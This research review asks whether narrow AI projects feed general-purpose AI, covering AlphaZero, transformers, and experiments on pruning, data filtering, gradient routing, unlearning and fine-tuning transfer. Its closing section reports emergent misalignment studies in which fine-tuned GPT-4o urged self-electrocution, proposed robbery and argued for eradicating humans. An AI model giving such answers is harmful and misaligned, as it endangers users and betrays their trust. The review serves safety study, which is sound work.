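Go programmers could not copy Deep Blue's approach. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that because the game is so subtle, no scientist found successful rules of thumb for it, and programs had to learn how to judge a position. DeepMind then built a series of programs that needed less and less knowledge of any particular game.

| Program | What people still supplied | What its builders dropped | What it learned from |
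|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Rules of Go, its symmetries, human games | Hand-written scoring of positions | Databases of human games, then self-play |
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules of Go, its symmetries | Human games | Self-play |
| AlphaZero | Rules of each game | Symmetries and most tuning for particular games | Self-play |
| MuZero | The board or screen, the possible actions and the score | A built-in copy of the rules for planning | Its own play, with planning in a model it had learned |

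Some of the knowledge of Go built into AlphaGo Zero is easy to overlook, such as the symmetry of the board. A Go position poses the same problem when rotated or reflected, so DeepMind could turn each position into eight training examples. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns only move forward. DeepMind also designed AlphaGo Zero on the assumption that every game ends in a win or a loss, but chess games can be drawn. For AlphaZero, DeepMind removed both assumptions and used the same settings for every game, except that the amount of random exploration depended on how many legal moves a game typically offers.

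The rule by which AlphaZero's network learns from its own searches has no reference to chess or Go. For each position, the network gives a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of the final result, and the search gives better move probabilities, π. After the game, the program records the result *z* as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce

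*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term penalises a wrong estimate of the result. If the network's estimate was 0.2 and the program won, the penalty is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term, a sum over all moves, is large when the network gives a low probability to a move that the search favoured. The last term penalises very large weights.

Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours and the shogi champion program Elmo after less than two. Training was this fast partly because 5,000 of Google's AI chips were generating practice games, and four hours on that many chips equals more than two years on one. Silver and colleagues then ran 100-game matches with one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72. It beat Elmo 90 times, with two draws and eight losses, and won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo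 Zero that had trained for three days. AlphaZero and Stockfish ran on different kinds of hardware, so the chess match compared whole systems and not just their methods. But AlphaZero examined only 80,000 chess positions per second, against Stockfish's 70 million, which suggests that it was much better at choosing which positions to examine.

AlphaZero could look ahead only because its programmers had given it the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) removed this requirement with MuZero, a program that plans using three learned parts. The first turns observations into an internal state. The second predicts the next state and any immediate reward from that state and a possible action. The third estimates the best actions and the eventual result. During training, the program follows a recorded game for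 five steps and compares its predictions with the actions selected by the search, the rewards and the outcome. The internal state does not have to resemble the board, as long as it leads to good predictions.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games and beat the previous best system in 42 of them. Its median Atari score was about 20 times that of human testers. But in its main Atari test it needed 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of play at normal speed. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not apply it to games with hidden information, such as poker. Planning helped much less in Atari than in Go, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate.

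The method therefore became more general with every step, while each trained network remained narrow. MuZero's method also spread beyond games. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites a project that applied it to video compression. But this is still far from a general-purpose model, because video compression, like a game, offers a clear score and endless practice, and most of what people do offers neither.

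### From translation to GPT-3

The transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, is the strongest case of a narrow project leading to general-purpose models. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French. One half of the network processed the English sentence, and the other half generated the translation one piece at a time.

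The transformer's central operation, attention, calculates how much each word should draw on the others. The network gives each of the other words a relevance score and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of word *i* = e^(score of word *i*) / sum of e^(score) over all the words.

When the network processes "pen" in Bar-Hillel's sentence, "box" might score 2 and two other words 0. "Box" would then get a weight of about 79% and the others about 11% each, so "box" would have the most influence on how the network represents "pen". Training determines the scores, and nothing in the formula is specific to translation. During training, the network can process all the words of a text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. The most widely used of these chips, graphics processors, were originally made for video games.

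OpenAI took the half of the transformer that generates text and gave it a different task, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay by Mitchell, gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…". A trained GPT model should give "deserved" a high probability and "apocalypse" a very low one. The model's penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was 50% and about 4.6 if *p* was 1%. Training changes the model's weights to make the penalty smaller, then moves on to the next piece of text.

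This change greatly increased the supply of training data. A translation system learns from sentences that people have already translated, which are limited in number. A model that predicts the next token can learn from almost any text, because the text already contains each token the model has to predict.

The variety of the training data also explains how the single objective of next-token prediction can produce many abilities. A model trained only on chess games would learn only to predict chess moves, but web pages and books contain translated phrases, sums, computer programs, medical questions with answers, and arguments with replies. To predict what follows "The capital of Peru is", a model needs to know some geography. To predict what follows "48 + 76 =", it must have seen that sum or be able to add. A model with limited room in its weights cannot memorise every sum, so learning a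 general method of addition reduces its prediction error more than memorising does.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion parameters and gave the first widely noticed evidence of this breadth. Users could describe a new task in words and put a few solved examples before the question, without changing the model's weights, which researchers call few-shot learning. OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 specifically to add, but in the company's tests it got about a third of three-digit additions right without an example, about two-thirds with one example and about 80% with dozens. Its method of addition was still unreliable, and it got fewer than one in ten five-digit additions right. Few-shot examples also helped it translate and answer general-knowledge questions.

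Critics quickly found other weaknesses. The economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with your eyes closed. One answer was that it was not safe, another was that it was safe "if you close your eyes", and a third was a question about whether he had a TV.

Researchers built GPT-3 using a network design from Google's translation work, which they could reuse because Google had published it. GPT-3 was not an extension of any Google translation system. Building it also took a decision to train on very broad data and a great deal of money for computing, so publishing the design did not commit anyone to building a general-purpose model. This matters for proposals to limit AI because a rule about the breadth of training data could in principle have allowed the translator and forbidden GPT-3.

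Bar-Hillel's argument helps explain why translation was such a productive narrow task. He was right that translating well takes knowledge of the world as well as of language, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to write that knowledge down as an encyclopedia and program the inferences. Language models learned much of it from text, and they handle the toy-box story easily. A task that requires so much general knowledge may be more likely to produce general methods than one like chess, where the rules define everything that matters.

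### The sceptics and the models of 2026

Of Mitchell's three examples in 2021, GPT-3 has since become the hardest to reconcile with her argument, because its method, unlike Deep Blue's, led to general-purpose AI. The Yale Review essay acknowledges that current systems can talk about seemingly any topic, write complex programs and win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Mitchell still doubts that these systems have humanlike understanding. She calls their intelligence "jagged" because they do very well on some problems and fail on others that people find similar. In one of her examples, the task is to work out how many kiwis Oliver has if he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, since small kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details like this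 made every model they tested perform substantially worse. Their tests date from 2025 at the latest, so they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Mitchell argues more broadly that the ability to do one task predicts the ability to do a related one less reliably in AI than in people. This supports her original warning against treating a high score as a measure of general intelligence.

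In early 2026, the philosopher Eddy Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that human-level machine intelligence has arrived by any reasonable criteria. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, reports that they define general intelligence by breadth and depth, without requiring perfection. Duraisamy revised the sceptic's guide to AI he had been writing for 2026, partly because recent models had amazed him. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and his colleagues also argue that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that such claims confuse high test scores with flexibility in the real world.

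A third group thinks the concept of AGI is flawed. Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues ask in a 2026 paper whether even humans are truly general, and argue in its title that AI "must embrace specialization". *The intelligent AI-based instruments of the future* (2026) reprints part of the paper's abstract. If they are right, narrow systems are neither lesser versions of a general system nor steps toward one.

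Part of this dispute is about what "general intelligence" should mean, and governments can decide what to allow without settling that. The same models write software, answer medical questions and operate computers whether or not they count as AGI. The sceptics were therefore wrong about what narrow research could contribute in at least one case, because a method from it now supports systems with very broad abilities.

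Their warning about the last step has proved more accurate. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Mitchell writes that ten years later, AI has not replaced any radiologists and there is a severe shortage of them. Classifying scans is only part of a radiologist's work, and success at that part was a poor predictor of how soon machines could do the rest.

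### How far the cases generalise

These cases are a biased sample because they are famous. People write about the transformer because it became important, but rarely about a program that sorted parcels for ten years without influencing later research. We therefore cannot use these cases to estimate what share of narrow projects contribute to general ones.

Even if nearly every narrow project is harmless, narrow research as a whole could still speed up work on AGI if there are many projects. As an invented example, if one narrow project in 500 produces a method that significantly speeds up that work, the people who run any one project can fairly say that theirs will almost certainly not contribute. But if the projects are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 contributes is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%.

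How much a narrow project seems to have passed on also depends on when it is judged. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two rival schools in early AI, one using symbols and logic and the other trying to model the brain. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* showed that early neural networks could solve only a limited range of problems, and the second school looked like a dead end for decades afterwards. An older article in American Heritage called artificial networks "extremely crude simulations" of the brain and noted that they typically had only thousands of neurons. A historian writing then might have concluded that neural networks had passed on nothing. From about 2010, larger datasets, faster chips and better training made them the basis of nearly all AI. Macklovitch (1996), in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, was still defending Bar-Hillel's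 forecast 35 years after he made it. Expert systems may also turn out to have passed on more than they now seem to have.

The cases also do not show what would have happened without the narrow projects. Researchers were already using other kinds of network to predict the next word before 2017, and someone might have invented a similar design for speech recognition or for language modelling itself. In that case, a model like GPT-3 would have arrived only a little later without translation research, but otherwise the delay might have been long. Controlled experiments can compare narrow and broad training directly, but they cannot test how a whole field would have developed under different circumstances.

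We also do not know how well specialised systems would work by now if they had received the same money and talent as general-purpose models. Broad training on text works, but general-purpose models succeeded after companies had spent enormous sums on them, and specialised systems in most fields never received comparable investment. AlphaFold is a partial exception, and its later versions borrowed the idea of attention from language research.

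## Experiments on building narrow models, from scratch or out of general ones

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) ran a small-scale controlled experiment in which they trained the same network twice and changed only the data. They asked whether a model could be good at mathematics or programming without also knowing about Roman history and home cooking, as the best models do. Such a model would be cheaper to run and might have fewer dangerous abilities. Developers could train it on narrow data from the start, or train a general model and cut away what the task does not need.

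### Learning the parts before the whole

The experiment on training from scratch used parity. The parity of a string of bits (zeros and ones) is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even, so the parity of 1011 is 1. Parity is hard to learn gradually because changing any one bit changes the answer, so a network that has found three of the four relevant bits still does no better than guessing.

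Each training example had 64 bits, but only 16 of them mattered, in four groups of four. Nobody told the network which ones. Four extra "control" bits indicated the task. If one control bit was on, the answer was the parity of one group. If all four were on, the answer was the parity of all 16 bits, which a network can work out from the four smaller answers:

| Group | Bits | Parity |
|---|---|---|
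| A | 1011 | 1 |
| B | 0110 | 0 |
| C | 1000 | 1 |
| D | 1110 | 1 |
| All 16 bits | Nine ones in total | 1 |

The four group parities form the string 1011, whose parity is also 1. The large task is therefore a small parity task on the results of four others.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the five tasks and 40 on the 16-bit task alone. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of the networks trained on the mixture learned the 16-bit task, most of them within 200 million. None of the networks trained on that task alone learned it. The 16-bit task made up only a fifth of the mixture, so for the same total number of examples, the networks trained on it alone were trained on five times as many from that task.

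The number of possible choices helps explain this. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Finding four small groups separately is far easier than finding all 16 bits at once, even though a network does not test the choices one by one. Once the network has found the groups, it only has to combine four values. The researchers suggest that the first layer computes the small parities and the second combines them. As this explanation predicts, networks with two hidden layers learned much faster than networks with one. However, 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also learned the 16-bit task from the mixture, without a second hidden layer to combine the parities. Broad training therefore seems to help in some further way that nobody has explained.

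The benefit depends on how the skills are related. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, studied parity tasks in which no skill is built from another. In their mathematical model, the strength *r* of a skill after training time *T* is

*r*(*T*) = 1 / (1 + (1/*r*₀ − 1)e^(−2*ηfT*)),

where *r*₀ is its strength at the start, *η* is the learning rate and *f* is the share of training examples that practise this skill. A fully learned skill has a strength of 1. No other skill appears in the formula, and halving *f* doubles the time needed, so adding other tasks to the data only slows the network down. The model takes the skills as given, whereas a real network has to discover them. Nam and colleagues allowed for this with one constant, which they set using a network that learned a single skill. The adjusted model then predicted when a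 network would learn each of five skills.

Broad training was necessary in the first experiment because the small parities were prerequisites for the large one. The mixture contained only those prerequisites and the target, so the result does not suggest that a network has to be trained on unrelated subjects. Developers who knew every prerequisite of a skill could train a fairly narrow model on just those and the skill itself. But nobody knows all the prerequisites for writing good software, which may depend on arithmetic, following an argument in English and knowing what the program's users do for a living.

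Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and do not know whether real tasks show equally strong effects. They point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text, as language models do. AlphaZero's chess network did not need broad training either, since it became superhuman by playing only chess. The experiment shows that some narrow skills are much easier to learn as part of a broader set, but results from a parity task cannot establish which valuable skills are like this.

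### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

If a skill does require broad training, developers can still try to narrow the model afterwards, for example by pruning it, which means removing parts of the network such as individual neurons. Michaud and colleagues switch off each part in turn, measure how much the model's average error on the wanted task changes, and remove the parts that change it least. This would take too long in large models, so there they estimate the change from the slope of the error.

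Distillation trains a new, usually smaller "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher" network. For a badly written 8, the teacher might give 90% to "8" and 7% to "6". The student gets more information from these probabilities than from the correct answer alone, because they also indicate which mistakes are reasonable.

Pruning would be simple if each skill had its own neurons. To find out whether this is the case, the researchers trained small networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks and tried to keep only one family. The two often shared neurons. When the researchers pruned a network as much as they could without losing the wanted family, a little retraining often brought back some of the unwanted one. In other networks, pruning separated the two families cleanly. The outcome depended on chance features of training, such as the starting weights.

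A further stage of training on the wanted family made the separation more reliable. During this stage, the researchers added a group-lasso penalty, which rewards the network for doing without whole neurons. The network minimises

*L* + *λ* Σ_*g* √(Σ_{*i* in *g*} *θᵢ*²),

where *L* is the ordinary error on the wanted task, each group *g* contains all the weights *θᵢ* of one neuron, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with two weights of 3 and 4 adds 5*λ*. If both weights halve, it adds 2.5*λ*. The penalty falls in proportion to the neuron's size, so the pressure on a neuron stays just as strong when it is already small, and a neuron that does nothing for the wanted task shrinks to almost zero. After this treatment the researchers could prune more neurons, and they could not recover the unwanted family however many or few they removed.

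They then trained a general model on real data. With two layers of 1,200 neurons, it recognised all ten handwritten digits with 98.7% accuracy. They wanted a much smaller network that recognised the even digits with at least 97% accuracy. Pruned networks generally reached this level with fewer training examples than distilled networks or networks trained from scratch. Among networks with fewer than 25 neurons, only pruned ones reached it consistently.

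The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, a general-purpose model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and the narrow task was predicting the next token in Python programs. The predictions worsened quickly as neurons were removed, but a small amount of training on Python reversed the decline. For a given size and amount of new data, the pruned model did much better than one trained from scratch or one distilled from a larger Llama. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train Llama itself, so pruning saves compute only for people who already have a general model. It is less useful to anyone who wants narrow systems so that nobody has to build general ones.

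Surprisingly, after moderate retraining, removing randomly chosen neurons left models about as capable as removing the neurons with the lowest scores. If Llama had separate "Python neurons" and "non-Python neurons", the choice should have mattered. The researchers concluded that the relevant features are probably spread across much of the network, at least as measured by their scores. Retraining may also have hidden a difference by repairing both kinds of damage. The researchers acknowledge that their pruning method was simple and that a better one might separate skills more cleanly.

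The pruning experiments did not measure whether the digit and Python models had lost their other skills. The Python model might have forgotten how to answer chemistry questions or write a persuasive letter, or it might do these things nearly as well as before. This need not matter to a company that wants to save memory, but it is the most important measurement for safety, because a small model may still have a wide range of skills.

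### Models that divide their work among experts

*Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2025) did measure other subjects. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, has 256 experts per layer. For each of three subjects, mathematics, science and programming, Dong and colleagues listed the 128 experts in each layer that the router relied on most. They then removed the experts that appeared on only one of the three lists.

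| Experts removed | Mathematics score | Science score | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Those only for mathematics | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Those only for science | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Those only for programming | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Each removal did most of its damage in its own subject. The small gains elsewhere may be chance.

The choice of experts also mattered greatly. Dong and colleagues used 25 sample problems from a field to decide which half of the experts to keep for it. The resulting models averaged 66.6 across eight tests, compared with 67.2 for the full model and 17.4 with a random half of the experts. Two differences between the experiments could explain why this seems to be the opposite of the Llama result. Dong and colleagues did not retrain the model after pruning, so nothing repaired a bad choice. They also removed whole experts,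 among which training had divided DeepSeek-R1's work, whereas Llama has no such division.

Separation of this kind is enough to save memory but not to remove a dangerous skill. Without its mathematics experts, DeepSeek-R1 still scored 67 on problems from a hard competition, a loss of an eighth of its original score. A similar drop in the ability to design nerve agents would probably do little to make a model safer.

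Experts may also be the wrong unit to select when extracting a narrow model. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) locates specialisation in particular neurons within and across experts. In tests on six models, keeping 75% of the neurons preserved about 90% to 98% of performance, while keeping half preserved between 44% and 88%. The method kept one set of neurons for all subjects, so these results show how much of a model can be removed overall but provide little evidence on whether ability in one subject can be kept without the others.

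### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Some developers instead remove a single dangerous subject from an otherwise broad model. The most direct way is to keep that subject out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text, filtering the data for some of them. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list, and the researchers dropped all flagged documents, 8.4% of the total, from the main stage of training. For the final stage, one version used a second program to keep flagged documents that were probably harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

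The standard test offers four answers to each question, and always picking the longest one gives a score of 46%. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On a stricter version, in which a model judges each answer separately, the filtered models scored no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models could still answer many of the questions when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, so filtering had removed the facts without weakening the models' ability to read and use them. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs specific documents to learn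 a laboratory technique but no specialised knowledge to be rude.

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. If a painter's biography contains one paragraph about her cancer treatment, the filter has to keep or discard the entire text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, a harder test than separating medicine from a field like law. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

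The largest model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on medical examination questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging because researchers can rarely afford to run such experiments at the scale of commercial models. However, medicine was only a stand-in for dangerous abilities, since models of this size are too weak to show whether filtering removes those.

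### Confining a subject to removable parts

Filtering produces one model per training run, so a company that wants a version with virology for vaccine researchers and a version without it for everyone else has to pay for training twice. Gradient routing is meant to produce both from one run. In ordinary training, each example yields a gradient, which shows how to adjust every weight in the network to reduce the model's error. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes how to mask the gradient so that certain examples adjust only certain parts of the network, which developers can later delete.

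Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a version of the method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters. The model learned from English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers reserved a small part of each layer for biology: 64 of its 4,096 neurons and one of its 32 attention heads (the units that perform the attention calculation).
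2. Biology articles adjusted only the reserved part.
3. A tenth of the other articles trained the rest of the network with the reserved part switched off, so that it learned to manage alone.
4. The remaining articles trained the whole network in the usual way.
5. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

At the same level of general knowledge, the resulting model had less knowledge of biology than a model trained without any biology articles. It had less even than a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles, while retaining more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects. In exchange, its general knowledge lagged slightly, by the equivalent of 5% or 6% of the training compute.

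A model trained on the biology articles can end up with less knowledge of biology than one trained without them, because labels are never complete. An article about an explorer may describe the animals he found, and a filtered model learns from it. With gradient routing, the reserved part of the network starts learning biology early in training, so unlabelled biology mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with 144 million tokens of Spanish left unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish part, the rest of the network retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from just under a million tokens. The leak was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

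*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. The researchers gave a model with 800 million parameters a large shared core and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module can be switched on or off, so one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions. Five of these performed about as well as five models trained separately on filtered data, for a fifth of the total training compute. The method's results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

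Modules had a clear advantage when the researchers labelled only half the data. Each model's score was the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to predict text on the removed subjects equally well. Filtered models scored 0.85, meaning that they had lost very little. The modular model scored 0.60. Its score was not lower because much of what it takes to predict a virology paper is ordinary English, which the core learns from other text.

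Roland and colleagues did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also warn that abilities that overlap heavily may be impossible to separate by any method. For example, knowing how a virus enters a cell helps people both block the virus and make it more infectious, and the same module would hold that knowledge for both uses.

### Unlearning

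Most existing models have already learned dangerous subjects, and retraining them without those subjects is expensive. Unlearning is a cheaper method that trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of a subject, for example by making it as uncertain as possible about text on that subject. But it tends to suppress an ability without removing the underlying knowledge. When Roland and colleagues applied one such method to their virology, cybersecurity, physics and Lisp data, further training mostly reversed the effect.

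Further training can undo the effects of any of these techniques. A model generally acquires the missing ability more slowly if it never learned the subject, or learned it only in parts of the network that developers have since deleted.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) combines unlearning with distillation. The researchers first made a model unlearn Korean or arithmetic, then trained a student with random starting weights to imitate it. The student copies the teacher's behavior, which shows little of the unlearned skill, and does not inherit the traces of that skill that remain in the teacher's weights. According to Rathi and Radford, such a student can match a model trained only on harmless data. But each student went through as many training updates as the original model, so the combination loses much of the compute savings of unlearning.

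### Separable skills or one algorithm

Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a general-purpose model is a huge collection of separate skills, each with its own circuit (a group of connected features that does one job), or whether its ability in every subject comes mainly from a single algorithm that it applies to whatever it reads. Their experiments could not settle this question.

If the skills are separate, strong narrow systems should be possible. Developers could move the circuits for programming into a small model that programs as well as the original and can do little else. Where skills depend on simpler ones, developers might still have to train a broader model first. Somebody would then have to keep that broader model secure, even if the public received only the narrow one.

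The prospects for narrow models would be much worse if a single algorithm produced all of a general model's abilities. The algorithm that made the model good at programming would also make it good at chemistry and persuasion. Removing it would ruin the model's programming, and keeping it would let the model learn other subjects from a few documents. Developers could make such a model ignorant of those subjects or restrict what it can access, but they could not make it strong at one subject and incapable of learning others.

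The experiments give some support to each view. Facts about different subjects can be separated fairly well, as the removal of medicine from biology shows, and DeepSeek-R1's experts are partly specialised. But the models in *Deep Ignorance* could use passages about a subject they had never been trained on, which suggests that the ability to read and reason is not specific to any one subject. The successful experiments also removed only one subject and kept everything else. A narrow system requires keeping one subject at full strength and removing everything else, which is much harder.

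Large models may have a general core that serves every subject, with specialised knowledge around it. Roland and colleagues built their model this way, with a core ten times as wide as each module. They also tried an older design with a separate module for each subject and no shared core. It performed poorly on subjects with little data because each module had to learn basic language for itself. If large models are organised around a shared core, a narrow programming system would consist of that core and a programming module, and its safety would depend mostly on what the core can do alone.

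## Experiments on whether narrow training spreads to other abilities and behaviour

A company that wants a medical model will usually take a general-purpose model and train it further on medicine, which is called fine-tuning. Many experiments have tested how fine-tuning on one subject affects a model's other abilities and its behaviour in unrelated conversations. Nearly all of them start with a model already trained on a large part of the internet, so they can show whether narrow training makes a general model narrow, but not whether a system that was narrow from the start becomes general. A few experiments with models trained from scratch on one subject are more relevant to the second question.

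### Training a general model on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used two methods to train Qwen3-14B-Base, a general-purpose model with 14 billion parameters, solely on about 47,000 mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce worked solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was correct.

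| Test | What it measures | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA | Advanced science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
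| CoQA | Answering questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both versions became much better at mathematics, science and planning. But supervised fine-tuning made the model worse at the other four tasks, while reinforcement learning made it better at three of them and left its instruction-following about the same. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested more than 20 models that other groups had trained to reason.

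Supervised fine-tuning seems to do more damage than reinforcement learning because it changes the model's choice of words almost everywhere. In one test, a user asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets. Supervised fine-tuning had changed how highly the model ranked 158 of the tokens in its response, while reinforcement learning had changed only 14. The 158 included many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which suit working through a hard equation more than writing an email.

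The gains from reinforcement learning are less impressive than they look. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average percentage gain on other tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics. The result is 29% for tests that need little reasoning, but it would be about 5% without CoQA, where the score rose by 182%. The model initially answered only a tenth of CoQA's questions correctly, perhaps mainly because it didn't give its answers in the expected form, and almost any training on questions and answers could fix that.

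Other results suggest that some of the improvement comes from drawing out abilities the model already had. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles each raised a smaller Qwen model's score on MATH500 by roughly 20 points. Since training on puzzles helped nearly as much as training on mathematics, the model probably learned little new mathematics. Training on other subjects, however, did very little for logic and puzzles.

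### Why the same training helps one model and harms another

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same mathematics problems and added Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model. Reinforcement learning again made both models better at mathematics. On many tests outside mathematics, the Qwen and Gemma scores moved in opposite directions. Supervised fine-tuning made Gemma worse on every test outside mathematics, perhaps because it was copying solutions written by a Qwen model. When the researchers added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, programming improved but many other subjects did not.

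Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes how often a model chooses each of its strategies. Suppose a model uses algebra on 50% of its attempts at a type of question, exhaustive search on 30% and a diagram on 20%. If algebra and search work equally well on the training problems and diagrams work less well, then in the idealised theory the model drops diagrams and keeps the other two in their old proportions, using algebra 62.5% of the time and search 37.5%. A new task that needs algebra becomes easier, but one that needs a diagram becomes impossible. Real training is less extreme, but the example shows how the same training could help with one task and hurt another.

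Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies Qwen used before and after reinforcement learning on 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the attempts after training used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at that question. This is weak evidence that training created new strategies, because a strategy the original model uses 5% of the time has about a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

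Research within mathematics also suggests that training transfers better between problems with the same method of solution than between problems on the same topic. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) compares training on problems that share either a topic or a method with the test problems. Sharing a method helped more in all 40 comparisons, across five models. This may be why skills sometimes carry over between subjects that look unrelated. In *ChessArena* (2025), training Qwen3-8B on chess improved its scores on a mathematics competition and a set of logic puzzles. The gains came mainly from reinforcement learning, while supervised training on chess could lower programming scores.

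Some apparent transfer between subjects comes from the teacher model. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that small models improved at mathematics after a stronger model, the teacher, corrected their attempts at programming or science questions. Changing the teacher affected the results more than changing the subject. The result does not show that programming practice itself makes a model better at mathematics, because the teacher's corrections can pass on its own mathematical ability.

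These experiments give developers little basis for predicting what narrow training will do to a general model's other abilities. Even when scores fell, the model usually kept a wide range of skills. Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics made Qwen a worse general-purpose model, but not a narrow one. It could still solve about a fifth of the programming problems and follow precise instructions 42% of the time.

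### Insecure code and unrelated conversations

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. For instance, an answer might let anyone who types a certain phrase into a search box read a company's whole database. The researchers then asked the model about other things. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

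The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but only 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. Training on secure code did not produce this misalignment, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user said it was for teaching computer security. These controls suggest that the effect depended on whether the answers implied an intention to harm the user, and not on the flawed code alone.

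In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. For each area they wrote 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer produced broad misalignment, while training on the correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a GPT-4o model trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

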